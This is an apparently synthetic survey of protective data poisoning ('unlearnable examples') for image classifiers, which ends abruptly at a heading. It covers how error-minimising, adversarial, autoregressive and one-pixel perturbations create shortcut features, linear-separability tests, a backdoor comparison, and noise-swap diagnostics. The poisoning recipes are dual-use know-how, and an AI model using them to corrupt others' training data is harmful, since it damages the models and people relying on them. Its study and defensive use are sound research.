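# Shortcut features from protective data poisoning, and what saliency maps show of them

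## Protective perturbations and shortcut learning

A protective perturbation is a small change made to an image before it is published, so that a machine-learning model trained on the image performs badly on ordinary images. The changed image looks almost the same to a person. People usually do this to guard against unwanted data collection. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) cite a private company that collected more than three billion face images without consent and used them to build commercial recognition models. An image with such a perturbation is a protected image, and an image without one is a clean image. Researchers call a set of protected images unlearnable examples, or an availability attack.

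An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a score for each possible label. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable values called parameters. Training means running labelled images through the classifier, measuring its error with a number called the loss, and adjusting the parameters slightly to lower the loss, many thousands of times. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on images not used in training. Most experiments on protective perturbations use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as bird, ship and truck. Random guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10, while ResNet-18, a standard image network, scores about 94 or 95% after ordinary training.

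Data poisoning means altering training data to harm the model trained on it. Some attacks aim to cause one particular mistake, while an availability attack lowers accuracy overall. A protective perturbation is an availability attack carried out by the owner of the data. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes five kinds of image protection, from filters against face recognition to CAPTCHAs, in which the defender likewise acts as the attacker. In the setting of *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021), the owner can alter the images only once and has no influence on how anyone trains a model on them.

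### The two-level objective

Perturbations can protect images even when training appears to succeed. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021), a ResNet-18 trained on protected images labelled 99.99% of them correctly, but only 6.16% of their clean originals. Whoever trained that model would have seen the loss fall as expected and had no reason to worry until they ran it on a normal photograph.

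Written out, the owner's problem has two levels:

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(F(x;\theta(\delta)),\,y)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i)$$

In the right-hand part, the person training the model takes the protected images $x_i+\delta_i$ with their true labels $y_i$ and finds the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the loss $L$ of the network $F$. In the left-hand part, the owner picks the perturbations $\delta$ so that those parameters maximize the loss on clean images from the distribution $D$. Nobody can solve this directly for a deep network, because each improvement to $\delta$ would require tracing its effect through an entire training run. Every practical method therefore solves an easier problem that is intended to produce the same outcome.

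The set $S$ keeps the perturbation faint. It usually lets each pixel value change by at most 8/255, or eight steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. Huang and colleagues allowed 16/255 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Other teams instead cap the overall length of the perturbation (its L2 norm). A cap of 1 on a CIFAR-10 image, spread evenly over its 3,072 pixel values, allows a change of about 4.6/255 in each. Random noise this small does little damage. When Fowl and colleagues added random noise within the 8/255 limit, the trained model still reached 90.52% accuracy.

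### Perturbations from optimisation

Huang and colleagues introduced error-minimising noise, which makes each training image as easy as possible to classify. They alternate between two operations:

1. Train a ResNet-18 for ten steps on the images with their current noise.
2. Hold the network fixed and adjust the noise on every image in 20 small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss, cutting back any change that exceeds the limit.

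The loop stops once the network misclassifies fewer than 1% of the noisy images. Both operations reduce the same loss, so the objective is one minimization nested inside another. It does not use clean images as a target. The reasoning was that training has nothing to correct on an image with almost no loss, so the model should learn nothing from its content.

Fowl and colleagues did the reverse, changing each image over 250 steps to raise the loss of a fixed network already trained on clean data. This produced adversarial examples, images with small changes that make a trained model answer wrongly. Researchers had mostly studied these as attacks on finished models, but Fowl and colleagues put them into a training set under their original, correct labels. In a class-targeted version, they also chose the wrong answer, so that every dog image, for example, was pushed towards "cat".

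A network trained on such dogs learns to associate faint cat features with the label "dog". It then labels clean cats as dogs, so its accuracy can fall below the 10% expected from guessing. The team tested this explanation by relabeling the perturbed images with the classes the original network assigned to them, such as "cat" for the altered dogs. Training with these labels raised accuracy on clean images from 6.25% to 75.69%. The perturbations therefore contain real features of the classes, but the original labels don't match those features.

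Huang and colleagues tried error-maximising noise with a separate perturbation for each image and concluded that it could not stop a network from learning, but Fowl and colleagues got their strongest results from this method. Huang's team used 20 steps per image, while Fowl's team used 250 and also simulated random crops and flips while crafting the noise. These differences may explain some of the gap in results.

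Protective perturbations can work by either lowering or raising the loss, which is strange. Yu and colleagues looked for what the two kinds have in common and found that a very simple classifier can predict the label from the perturbation alone.

### Patterns without optimisation

If an easily read label is enough, crafting the perturbation should not require a network. Yu and colleagues tested this with synthetic patches. Each class gets its own randomly chosen corner of a high-dimensional cube. For each image, the program draws a random point near its class's corner, which for CIFAR-10 means 25 numbers. It enlarges each number into a block of 8 by 8 pixels, crops the resulting pattern to the size of the image, reduces its amplitude until it is faint, and adds it to the image. Generating the perturbations for all of CIFAR-10 takes under three seconds, compared with roughly an hour for error-minimising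 noise. Without the blocks, a network trained with ordinary random cropping and flipping still had high test accuracy.

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, hide the class in a rule instead of a picture. The program fills the first two rows and columns of an empty grid with random numbers, then slides a window of 3 by 3 pixels across it. The ninth value in the window is always a weighted sum of the other eight:

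$$x_t = \beta_1 x_{t-1} + \beta_2 x_{t-2} + \dots + \beta_8 x_{t-8}$$

Each class has its own weights $\beta$, with one set per colour channel. The program discards the random border, scales the pattern to the permitted length and adds it to the image. Because the starting numbers differ, no two images carry the same pattern, but all patterns in a class follow the same rule. A filter made of the eight weights and a final −1 outputs exactly zero wherever the rule holds, and convolutional networks consist largely of small sliding filters. The same weights worked on three different ten-class datasets.

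*CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) blurs the images with a different filter for each class. Each filter is a small square grid in which one randomly chosen entry is 1 and the rest are random values between 0 and a blur setting, which is 0.3 for CIFAR-10. The method applies the class's filter to each image and rescales the result, so the change depends on the image and is largest along edges. The change is also not held to the usual size limit. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) reports that its average length is at least 3.8 times that of the other perturbations compared.

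In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) change only one pixel per image. For each class, they test eight extreme colours at all 1,024 positions, which gives 8,192 candidates. They score each candidate by the average change it would make across the class, divided by the variance of that change, so the highest score goes to a colour and position that stand out strongly and consistently. Every image in the class then gets that colour at that position. The change to the pixel can be as large as the colour scale allows, but the rest of the image stays the same.

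### What a class shares, and where the perturbation sits

Two properties of these perturbations matter when diagnosing a model later. The first is whether all images of a class share one perturbation (class-wise) or each image has its own (sample-wise). Error-minimising noise comes in both forms. The second is whether the perturbation covers the whole image or only a small part of it. The accuracies below are those each team reported for ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 test images. Perturbation size limits and training schedules differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

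| Construction | Within a class | Extent | Trained on clean images | Trained on protected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | Separate for each image | Whole image | 94.77% | 19.93% |
| Error-minimising noise, class-wise | Identical | Whole image | 94.95% | 16.42% |
| Adversarial examples | Separate for each image | Whole image | 94.56% | 6.25% |
| Synthetic patches | Variations on one mosaic | Whole image | 94.69% | 13.54% |
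| Autoregressive perturbation | Separate patterns, one rule | Whole image | 93.62% | 11.75% |
| Class-wise blur | One filter | Whole image, mostly edges | 94.66% | 18.48% |
| One pixel | Identical position and colour | One pixel | 94.01% | 15.56% |

Experiments with random noise show most clearly why a perturbation's link to the label matters. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues summarise earlier results in which accuracy stayed near 90% when each image had its own random noise, but fell to about 10% when all images in a class shared one random pattern. The noise is equally meaningless in both cases, but only the shared pattern predicts the label.

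Class-wise perturbations are easy to remove. Averaging the images of a class largely cancels their varied content and leaves the common pattern, which anyone can then subtract. A single leaked original would also reveal the pattern. Later work therefore moved towards sample-wise designs. The distinction between the two is not sharp, however. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) classifies both the synthetic patches and the autoregressive perturbations as class-wise, although both methods generate a new perturbation for every image and the images of a class share only the procedure for generating it.

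A shortcut's spatial extent matters because a heatmap, which is supposed to show which parts of an image drove a model's answer, shows only locations. If a single pixel encodes the label, the heatmap should highlight that pixel. But if faint noise across the whole image encodes it, the noise also covers the object, so a heatmap that highlights the object could reflect either one. Huang and colleagues tested intermediate cases by confining class-wise noise to a square at a random position in each image. A square of 16 by 16 pixels still cut accuracy to 19.19%, whereas one of 8 by 8 left it at 87.23%.

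### The present range of methods

Zhang, Xia and colleagues reviewed 187 works on keeping knowledge out of models or removing it afterwards, and sorted the protective perturbations into three families. Error-based methods raise or lower a training loss, as Fowl's and Huang's teams did. Distribution-based methods build patterns without optimisation through a network. Representation-based methods move a network's internal representation of an image away from the original or towards another target. The survey uses "shortcut" only for the patterns built without optimisation, which is narrower than the general meaning. Protective perturbations now exist for text, speech, music, video and three-dimensional point clouds, and for image generators as well as classifiers.

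Much of this growth responds to countermeasures. The best known is adversarial training, in which the trainer repeatedly alters the images to raise the loss, so that the model stops depending on faint details. It restored the accuracy of Fowl and colleagues' victim model to 83.01%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) countered this with noise designed to minimise the loss during adversarial training. Sadasivan and colleagues then found that converting those images to greyscale restored accuracy to 70.76%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that most image protections have so far been tested only against fixed or weakly adaptive opponents.

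### Why this counts as shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that fits the training set and works on new images from the same source, but fails on images from a systematically different source. An overfitted rule fails even on new images from the same source, while the intended rule works on both kinds of new image. In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training images are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, so the network learns to classify by position. It does well on new images with the same layout but drops to guessing when the shapes move.

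A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data but not in the data the model is meant for. A protective perturbation that predicts the label perfectly fits this definition closely. In the single-pixel case, the model would classify a new ship image as a ship if the ship pixel were added, so it has learned more than particular training images. The rule is useless on clean photographs because they don't have the pixel. Yu and colleagues note that clean images count as a different source because poisoning shifts the training data away from them. Adversarial examples fit the definition a little less closely, because their faint features do occur in clean images, where they indicate another class.

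The loss does not reward a network for using the ship rather than the pixel. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), which lists data poisoning among the deliberate sources of shortcuts, gives two common reasons why networks rely on them. The shortcut is easier to learn, and it often predicts the label with less noise than the content does. Wu and colleagues report a measurement consistent with this. When training accuracy first reached 90%, the parameters of a network trained on one-pixel images had moved much less from their starting values than those of a network trained on clean images.

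The shortcut account differs from Huang and colleagues' original explanation. They accepted that class-wise noise teaches the model a link between noise and label. For sample-wise noise they saw no explicit link, and argued that the model ignores images whose loss is already low. Both explanations predict poor test accuracy, so test accuracy alone cannot decide between them. The success of the synthetic patches, which nobody optimised to lower any loss, favours the shortcut account.

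The shortcut also has to be present in nearly all the training data. When Huang and colleagues protected 80% of CIFAR-10 with sample-wise noise and left the rest clean, the model reached 86.85% accuracy, compared with 84.30% when trained on the clean 20% alone. The clean images force the network to learn content, and the protected ones then add little. That may be good enough for the images' owner. But anyone who plants a shortcut so that the right diagnosis is known needs the model to depend on it, and so has to perturb the whole training set or at least a whole class.

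### How a backdoor trigger differs

A backdoor is also a planted pattern that a model learns to associate with a label. The poisoner adds a trigger, perhaps a small sticker or watermark, to some of the training images. The trained model behaves normally on clean inputs, and the attacker later adds the trigger to an input to force a chosen answer. With a protective perturbation, the damage appears on clean inputs, and nobody needs to add anything after training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, but they also write that unlearnable data degrades performance on all inputs, perturbed or clean. The 99.99% accuracy that Fowl and colleagues report on protected training images does not fit that claim.

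The learned association can serve both purposes. Huang and colleagues added the class-wise noise of a randomly chosen wrong class to clean test images and counted how often the model switched to that class. Error-maximising noise succeeded more than 75% of the time when it covered only 20% of the training data. Error-minimising noise and random noise needed at least 80% coverage to do about as well. A backdoor depends on training images without the trigger, because the model learns normal behaviour from them, and full protection leaves no such images in the training set.

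## Reading the label from the perturbation alone

If a network trained on protected images has learned the perturbation, then the perturbation must carry the label in a form that is easy to pick up. A researcher who has both the clean and protected versions of each image can check this without looking inside the network. The researcher subtracts the clean image from the protected one, which leaves only the perturbation, then trains a very simple classifier to predict the original labels from the perturbations and measures how well it does.

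The usual choice is a linear classifier. For each class $k$ it has one weight per pixel value, and its score for a perturbation $\delta$ is a weighted sum plus a constant:

$$s_k(\delta) = w_k \cdot \delta + b_k$$

A linear classifier predicts the class with the highest score. A set of examples is linearly separable if some choice of weights gets every label right. A linear classifier cannot combine edges into shapes or recognise an object that moves around the frame, so it does badly on photographs.

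### Linear fits to five sets of perturbations

Yu and colleagues noticed that the perturbations of a class lay close together in t-SNE plots, which draw high-dimensional data in two dimensions. To measure this, they flattened each CIFAR-10 perturbation into a list of 3,072 values, scaled it to length one and fitted a linear classifier. They also fitted a network with one hidden layer of 30 units, which they call a two-layer network. Two of their five sets of perturbations come from approximations to the two-level objective. DeepConfuse trains a second network to generate the noise, and NTGA replaces the victim network with a mathematical model of how very wide networks train.

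| Data | Linear classifier | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| DeepConfuse perturbations | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| NTGA perturbations | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Error-minimising noise | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial examples, no chosen wrong class | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial examples, chosen wrong class | 100.0% | 100.0% |

These are training accuracies, so they measure how well the classifier fits examples it has seen. A large enough model can fit anything, but this one has only 3,073 parameters per class for 50,000 examples, and it gets half of the clean images wrong.

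The networks that produced the noise all used a component called ReLU, which makes a network's output piecewise linear in its input, and the noise might be linear for that reason alone. To test this, Yu and colleagues replaced ReLU with tanh, a smoothly curved function, in the networks behind the error-minimising noise and the adversarial examples. The linear fits were between 92.7% and 100%, about the same as before, so ReLU alone does not explain the linearity.

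The label is therefore easy to recover from the perturbation alone, but this test does not show whether a deep network uses it. The test presents the noise by itself and at full strength. In training, the noise changes the pixels of a photograph by only a few brightness levels, far less than the photograph's own contrast, and a network could in principle ignore it.

### Separable noise made to order

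Yu and colleagues therefore ran the test in reverse. If a perturbation does damage because the label can be read from it, then noise with only that property, such as their synthetic patches described above, should also do damage.

The recipe guarantees separability at the start. The 25-dimensional cube used for CIFAR-10 has more than 33 million corners, and each class is a cloud of points around its own corner, stretched in random directions. As long as the cube's sides are long compared with the clouds, a flat surface fits between any two classes. The program then enlarges the numbers into blocks and shrinks the pattern to about 6/255 per pixel value.

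ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.69% to 13.54%. Accuracy also fell from 74.8% to 9.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 79.7% to 11.0% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Three other network designs scored between 10.6% and 28.3% on CIFAR-10.

When Yu and colleagues added the noise to a single class, accuracy on that class fell to 2.7%, while accuracy on the other nine averaged 94.7%. A general disturbance of training would have lowered accuracy on the other classes as well.

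This is much better evidence than the linear fits. The program generates the noise without using photographs or a network, so the noise contains only a code for the label, with no hidden features of real objects and nothing that exploits a quirk of a trained model.

The blocks are essential, however, because linear separability doesn't guarantee that the noise will still work after the trainer alters the images. Noise with a separate number for every pixel value is just as separable, yet it failed to protect images against ordinary cropping and flipping. Yu and colleagues suggest that the blocks help because neighbouring pixels then have similar values, as they do in natural images. A more concrete reason is that cropping shifts the image by a few pixels. If every pixel has its own value, a shift of one pixel puts each value where an unrelated one used to be. With blocks eight pixels wide,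 a sideways shift of two pixels leaves three quarters of each block in place.

### A theorem for random class-wise noise

The fits so far concern perturbations. A trainer gets images with the perturbation already mixed in, and the mixture could be harder to separate. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, proved a result about the mixture for one simple kind of noise. Each class $k$ gets a pattern $v_k$ with $d$ entries, and a coin toss sets each entry to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. Every image of the class gets the same pattern. For $N$ images with pixel values between 0 and 1, in $C$ classes, the protected images are linearly separable with probability at least

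$$1 - NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18} + e^{-d/32}\right)$$

The proof uses the patterns themselves as the classifier. To score an image for class $k$, take its inner product with $v_k$, meaning multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Suppose a protected image $x + v_y$ belongs to class $y$. Its score for the right class is

$$\langle v_y, x + v_y\rangle = \langle v_y, x\rangle + d\epsilon^2$$

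because each of the $d$ entries of $v_y$, multiplied by itself, gives $\epsilon^2$. Its score for a wrong class $k$ is

$$\langle v_k, x + v_y\rangle = \langle v_k, x\rangle + \langle v_k, v_y\rangle$$

The right class has a term that always adds up, while everything else is a sum of terms with random signs, which mostly cancel. Zhu and colleagues bound what remains using McDiarmid's inequality, a standard bound on how far a function of many independent random quantities strays from its average. The probability that $|\langle v_k, x\rangle|$ is at least $d\epsilon^2/3$ is at most $2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18}$. The probability that two different patterns overlap by $d\epsilon^2/4$ or more is at most $e^{-d/32}$.

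If neither happens, the right class scores more than $d\epsilon^2 - d\epsilon^2/3$, which is $\tfrac{8}{12}d\epsilon^2$. Each wrong class scores less than $d\epsilon^2/3 + d\epsilon^2/4$, which is $\tfrac{7}{12}d\epsilon^2$, so the right class scores highest by more than $\tfrac{1}{12}d\epsilon^2$. Summing the failure probabilities over all images and patterns gives the factor $NC$.

For CIFAR-10, $N = 50{,}000$, $C = 10$, $d = 3{,}072$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$, so $d\epsilon^2$ is about 3.02. The second exponential is negligible, but the first term in the bracket is $2e^{-0.168}$, or about 1.69. Multiplying by 500,000 gives roughly 845,000, so the lower bound on the probability is about −845,000. Since a probability can't be negative, the theorem guarantees nothing at this size. It would guarantee nothing even for one image and one pattern, because 1.69 is more than 1. For the bound to rise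 above zero with this many images and classes, either the noise would have to reach about 73/255, which anyone could see, or the images would have to be colour pictures roughly 290 pixels on a side.

In practice the classifier from the proof works anyway. Zhu and colleagues added such noise to CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and scored the images with the ten patterns, without any training, which classified 49,963 of the 50,000 protected images correctly. The bound is much more pessimistic because it has to hold even for an all-white image, and because the proof requires every inner product to stay within its limit, while a correct answer only requires the right score to be the largest.

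Zhu and colleagues also give a version of the theorem for patterns made of $k$ uniform regions, with $k$ replacing $d$ in both exponents. With 16 regions this bound is even more vacuous, yet a trained linear classifier fitted 99.87% of the images. The theorems are best read as explaining why we should expect separability, while the evidence that it occurs in small images comes from the experiments.

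But near-perfect separability did not always protect the images. After training on the coin-toss noise, ResNet-18 reached only 11.02% test accuracy, but DenseNet-121, which has more connections between its layers, reached 80.63%. DenseNet-121 had fallen to 10.6% on Yu and colleagues' block patterns. Both kinds of noise are linearly separable, so separability can't explain the difference. The coin-toss noise changes from pixel to pixel, like the version without blocks that failed in Yu and colleagues' test.

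### Detecting protection without the originals

Someone who has scraped a set of images has no clean originals to subtract from them. For this case, Zhu and colleagues use separability to test whether the set is protected. They train a linear classifier or a two-layer network on the images and conclude that the set is protected if training accuracy exceeds 70%. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the linear classifier reaches 46.53% and the two-layer network 57.33%. A three-layer network would fit clean images too well to show a clear gap in accuracy between clean and protected sets.

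In experiments on three image collections, the linear version missed six protected sets and the two-layer version missed one. The set that the two-layer version missed used a perturbation designed against networks that learn without labels. The two-layer network fitted it with 56.87% accuracy, slightly lower than for clean images. Their claim that two-layer networks detect all the poisons is therefore a little too strong.

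Even small perturbations can make the protected images almost linearly separable. With sample-wise error-minimising noise limited to 1/255, a linear classifier fits 76.63% of the images, rising to 93.15% at 2/255 and 99.87% at 4/255.

Zhu and colleagues applied strong random changes to the images during training: resized crops, flips, colour shifts and occasional conversion to greyscale. With these changes, the two-layer network fitted images with error-minimising noise to 27.28%, about the same as the 27.41% for clean images. ResNet-18, trained on the protected images with the same changes, reached 75.62% on clean test images, compared with 10.09% without them. When the small network could no longer find the label in the noise, the large one learned from the content, as the shortcut account predicts. This is suggestive but doesn't prove the account, because the changes do more than hide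 the noise.

They also tried to explain adversarial training in these terms, with less success. One of their theorems says that if class patterns of size $\epsilon$ make the images separable, and a trainer may alter each pixel by up to $\eta$, then suitably enlarged patterns of size $\epsilon + \eta$ keep the images separable whatever the trainer does. On this view, the protection depends on the gap between the noise size and the trainer's limit. With error-minimising noise of 8/255 and a trainer's limit of 2/255, accuracy did stay at 10.13%. At a limit of 4/255, the gap is still 4/255, enough for almost perfect separability by their own measurements, yet accuracy recovered to 69.92%. The size of the gap is evidently not the whole explanation. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem is about patterns built to withstand the trainer, and error-minimising noise is not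 built that way.

### Perturbations that protect without being linearly separable

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) showed in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* that protective perturbations can work without being linearly separable, contrary to what the evidence had suggested by 2022. They repeated the linear fits on a wider range of perturbations, and most again reached 100% accuracy or close to it. On autoregressive perturbations, in which each pixel is a weighted sum of its neighbours, the linear classifier reached only 39.58%, below the 53.88% it reached on clean photographs. A ResNet-18 trained on images protected with these perturbations still fell to 13.77% on clean ones.

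The construction explains why a linear classifier fails here. Each pattern starts from random numbers that are as likely to be negative as positive. Flipping the signs of these numbers flips the sign of every value in the pattern, but the new pattern still follows the same rule and belongs to the same class. So for every pattern $\delta$ in a class, its negation $-\delta$ is just as likely. Let $s(\delta) = w\cdot\delta + b$ be the score for class A minus the score for class B. To classify both a class A pattern and its negation correctly, $s(\delta)$ and $s(-\delta)$ must both be positive. Their sum is $2b$, so $b$ must be positive. The same argument for class B requires $b$ to be negative, so no linear classifier can get every pattern in both classes right.

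Measurements by Zhu and colleagues fit this argument. They scored how closely two perturbations point in the same direction, with 1 meaning identical directions and 0 unrelated ones. Pairs from the same class averaged 0.1232 for error-minimising noise but 0.0012 for autoregressive noise. Although each image has its own error-minimising pattern, the patterns within a class share something that a weighted sum can pick up, while autoregressive patterns share only the rule that generates them.

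A network can detect the rule if it has an added nonlinear step between the filter and the sum. The filter made from a class's weights outputs zero wherever that class's rule holds, and positive or negative values elsewhere. Those values can cancel in a plain sum, so the nonlinear step discards their signs and keeps only their distance from zero. In their 2022 paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used these filters to set the weights of a three-layer convolutional network by hand, and it classified the autoregressive perturbations perfectly.

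The table compares models fitted to the perturbations alone with models fitted to the protected images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted the linear models, and Zhu and colleagues fitted the two-layer networks, whose hidden layer was as wide as the input.

| Protection | Linear, perturbations alone | Linear, protected images | Two-layer, protected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 53.88% | 53.94% | 57.33% |
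| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 100% | 100.00% | 99.77% |
| Noise made to survive adversarial training | 100% | 77.21% | 99.41% |
| Autoregressive perturbation | 39.58% | 53.97% | 96.75% |

A linear classifier fits autoregressively protected images about as well as clean ones. Zhu and colleagues measured 46.96% on the protected images and 46.53% on the clean ones. A two-layer network fits 96.75% of the protected images but only 57.33% of the clean ones.

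The noise made to survive adversarial training is perfectly separable when the classifier sees only the perturbations, but not when it sees the images that carry them. Zhu and colleagues cite this noise as evidence that separability is unnecessary. They are right about the images, but the noise does not contradict Yu and colleagues' original observation, which was about perturbations. Only the autoregressive noise counts against the separability claim for both images and perturbations.

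The linear fits to images are more reliable for some methods than for others. For NTGA, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report 31.48% and Zhu and colleagues report 97.39%, a gap that ordinary differences in training are unlikely to explain. The two teams agree on the autoregressive images.

In these tests, linearly separable noise is enough to protect data if it also survives cropping and flipping, but protection does not require linear separability. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues propose that simplicity in a broader sense may describe protective noise better, since a small convolutional network can still classify the autoregressive patterns. That is probably right, but harder to refute. ResNet-18 can predict labels from any perturbation it learns as a shortcut, so "simple" has to mean that some much smaller model, chosen in advance, can do the same. Two-layer networks are a reasonable choice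 and have done well so far.

A linear fit near 100% is good evidence that a shortcut is available, but a low fit is no evidence that the images are safe to train on, because the shortcut may be one that a linear classifier cannot fit.

### Building the noise from a linear classifier

The most recent work takes the linear account as a design principle. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, generate perturbations with no deep network at all. They first train a linear classifier on the clean images. Then they hold it fixed and adjust each perturbation in 30 small steps, within the usual 8/255, to lower a loss with two parts:

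$$\lambda\, L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(\delta),\, y\big) + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x-\delta),\, \text{uniform}\big)$$

Here $f$ is the linear classifier. The first part is small when $f$ predicts the correct label $y$ from the perturbation alone. The second is small when the output of $f$ on the altered image is spread evenly over all the classes, so that it doesn't distinguish between them. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts, and Liu and colleagues use 0.9.

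The published image is $x - \delta$, so a protected bird image contains the negative of a pattern that $f$ classifies as "bird". A new network can learn to associate this negative pattern with "bird" as easily as it could the positive one, but that association is wrong for clean birds.

Generating the perturbations for all of CIFAR-10 takes about 40 seconds, compared with roughly 27 minutes for error-minimising noise on the same hardware. Training on the perturbed images lowers ResNet-18's test accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77%, and four other architectures reach between 14.05% and 20.32%. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18's accuracy falls from 72.70% to 2.11%.

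Liu and colleagues also tested each part of the loss alone. This separates the effect of a readable label from the effect of hidden content, which usually occur together. With only the second part, the perturbation hides the content from a linear classifier and carries no deliberate code for the label. ResNet-18 then reached 90.71% accuracy under standard cropping and flipping, so there was practically no protection. With only the first part, which makes the label readable, accuracy was 13.12%, about as low as with both. The protection therefore comes from the readable label, and hiding the content mainly makes the protection steadier when the trainer uses other random changes.

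They also argue that protective perturbations work by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. This claim is about the trained network, while the earlier fits were about the data, and it is harder to measure. As a proxy for linearity, they use vulnerability to a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. The attack uses the slope of the loss at the original image to decide which direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, then changes every pixel by the same fixed amount. It works best when the network is close to linear, because the slope then stays accurate over the whole step.

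They trained one network on a half-protected CIFAR-10 and another on only the clean images corresponding to the unprotected half. An attack of 1/255 lowered the first network's accuracy from 89.73% to 45.33% and the second's from 87.69% to 59.69%, so the protected images added 16.4 points to the loss in accuracy. Across the eight methods they tested at this setting, the added loss ranged from 9.6 to 25.4 points.

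That pattern is consistent, but linearity is only one possible reason for it. A network whose output is more sensitive to its input will also lose more accuracy under attack, whether or not its response is linear. Liu and colleagues' own measurements show that a network trained only on protected images is more sensitive to small input changes in almost every direction. Autoregressive noise is also hard to reconcile with their interpretation, because it caused one of the largest extra losses, 25.15 points, although no linear classifier can predict the labels from it. The effect is also hard to see when few images are protected. With 10% of the images protected, the two networks had accuracies of 61.93% and 61.84% after the 1/255 attack.

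Zhu and colleagues had earlier measured linearity more directly. They blended two images, ran the blend through the network and compared its scores with the same blend of the two images' separate scores. For a linear function, these scores match exactly. The average squared gap was 0.0002 for a network trained with class-wise error-minimising noise and 0.0189 for one trained on clean images. This is a better measure of linearity than an attack, but the gap also shrinks when a network's scores are all small. The comparison also covers only one kind of noise.

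Even if the networks do become more linear, that alone would not explain how badly they fail. Liu and colleagues mention that a purely linear classifier gets around 40% on CIFAR-10. A deep network reduced to a linear classifier should do about as well, but theirs got 12.77%. To score that low, a network must be basing its answers on something missing from clean images.

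## Swapping and removing the perturbation at test time

Even if a simple classifier can predict the label from the perturbation, a deep network might not use it. The most direct test is to change only the perturbation, keep the photograph the same, and see whether the trained network's prediction changes. If it does, the perturbation caused the change, because nothing else differed. This test doesn't require a theory of what happens inside the network.

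The simplest change is to remove the perturbation. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on protected CIFAR-10 images and then tested them on the clean originals. Accuracy was 23.87% for error-minimising noise and 11.13% for autoregressive perturbations. The networks had trained on perturbed versions of these same photographs, so unfamiliar content can't explain the low accuracy.

If accuracy is low after the noise is removed, the network may have relied on the noise alone, or it may use the content in a way that only works when the noise is also there. Swapping is more decisive because we can predict a specific label for each image if the network relies on the noise. For example, it should classify a truck carrying the noise from the bird class as "bird".

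### Nine test sets for one network

Zhu and colleagues included a swap in what they call a noise-learnability test. They trained a ResNet-18 on protected CIFAR-10 images and measured its accuracy on nine test sets. They repeated this for seven kinds of perturbation, and the table shows their results for three. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 is half the brightness range.

| Input | Label counted as correct | Error-minimising, sample-wise | NTGA | Autoregressive |
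|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | Image's | 10.00% | 10.10% | 13.63% |
| Protected image | Shared by both | 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| Noise alone | Noise's | 99.98% | 99.98% | 100.0% |
| Noise alone, plus 0.5 | Noise's | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Noise alone, minus 0.5 | Noise's | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Noise over an image of another class | Noise's | 99.91% | 99.80% | 99.53% |
| Noise over an image of another class | Image's | 0.00% | 0.06% | 0.18% |
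| Noise alone, plus random values of ±32/255 | Noise's | 84.84% | 11.10% | 10.14% |
| Noise alone, plus random values up to 32/255 | Noise's | 89.38% | 15.24% | 12.65% |

For the sample-wise error-minimising noise, the network scored 99.99% on protected images but 10.00% on clean ones, which is what it would get by giving the same answer to every image. The noise clearly matters, but a network that needs both noise and content could produce the same two results.

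The next set therefore contains only the noise, without the photographs. The noise values are at most 8/255 from zero, so the images are almost black. The noise alone was still enough for the network to give the right label 99.98% of the time. In two further tests, Zhu and colleagues added 0.5 to every noise value, which gives a grey image with faint noise, or subtracted 0.5, which gives negative values that no photograph contains. Accuracy was 100% both times, so the network's response to the noise barely depends on overall brightness.

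The swap adds the noise made for one image to a randomly chosen image of another class, so the noise and the image indicate different labels. The noise changes each pixel value by at most 8/255, and the image keeps its full contrast. The network still gave the noise's label 99.91% of the time and the image's label 0.00% of the time. Across all seven perturbations, between 99.53% and 100% of answers matched the noise, and at most 0.18% matched the image.

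A swap like this is a good test of whether a network relies on a planted shortcut, because the two explanations predict different answers for the same input and the experimenter knows both predictions in advance. Heatmaps and plots give less direct evidence, which is worth checking against a swap wherever possible.

However, this result covers only the network's answers. Even if the noise decides every answer, the inner layers could still hold useful information about the photograph. The swap also moves the whole perturbation at once, so it doesn't show which part of the picture the network used. That would require swapping one region at a time.

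### Random noise on top of the perturbation

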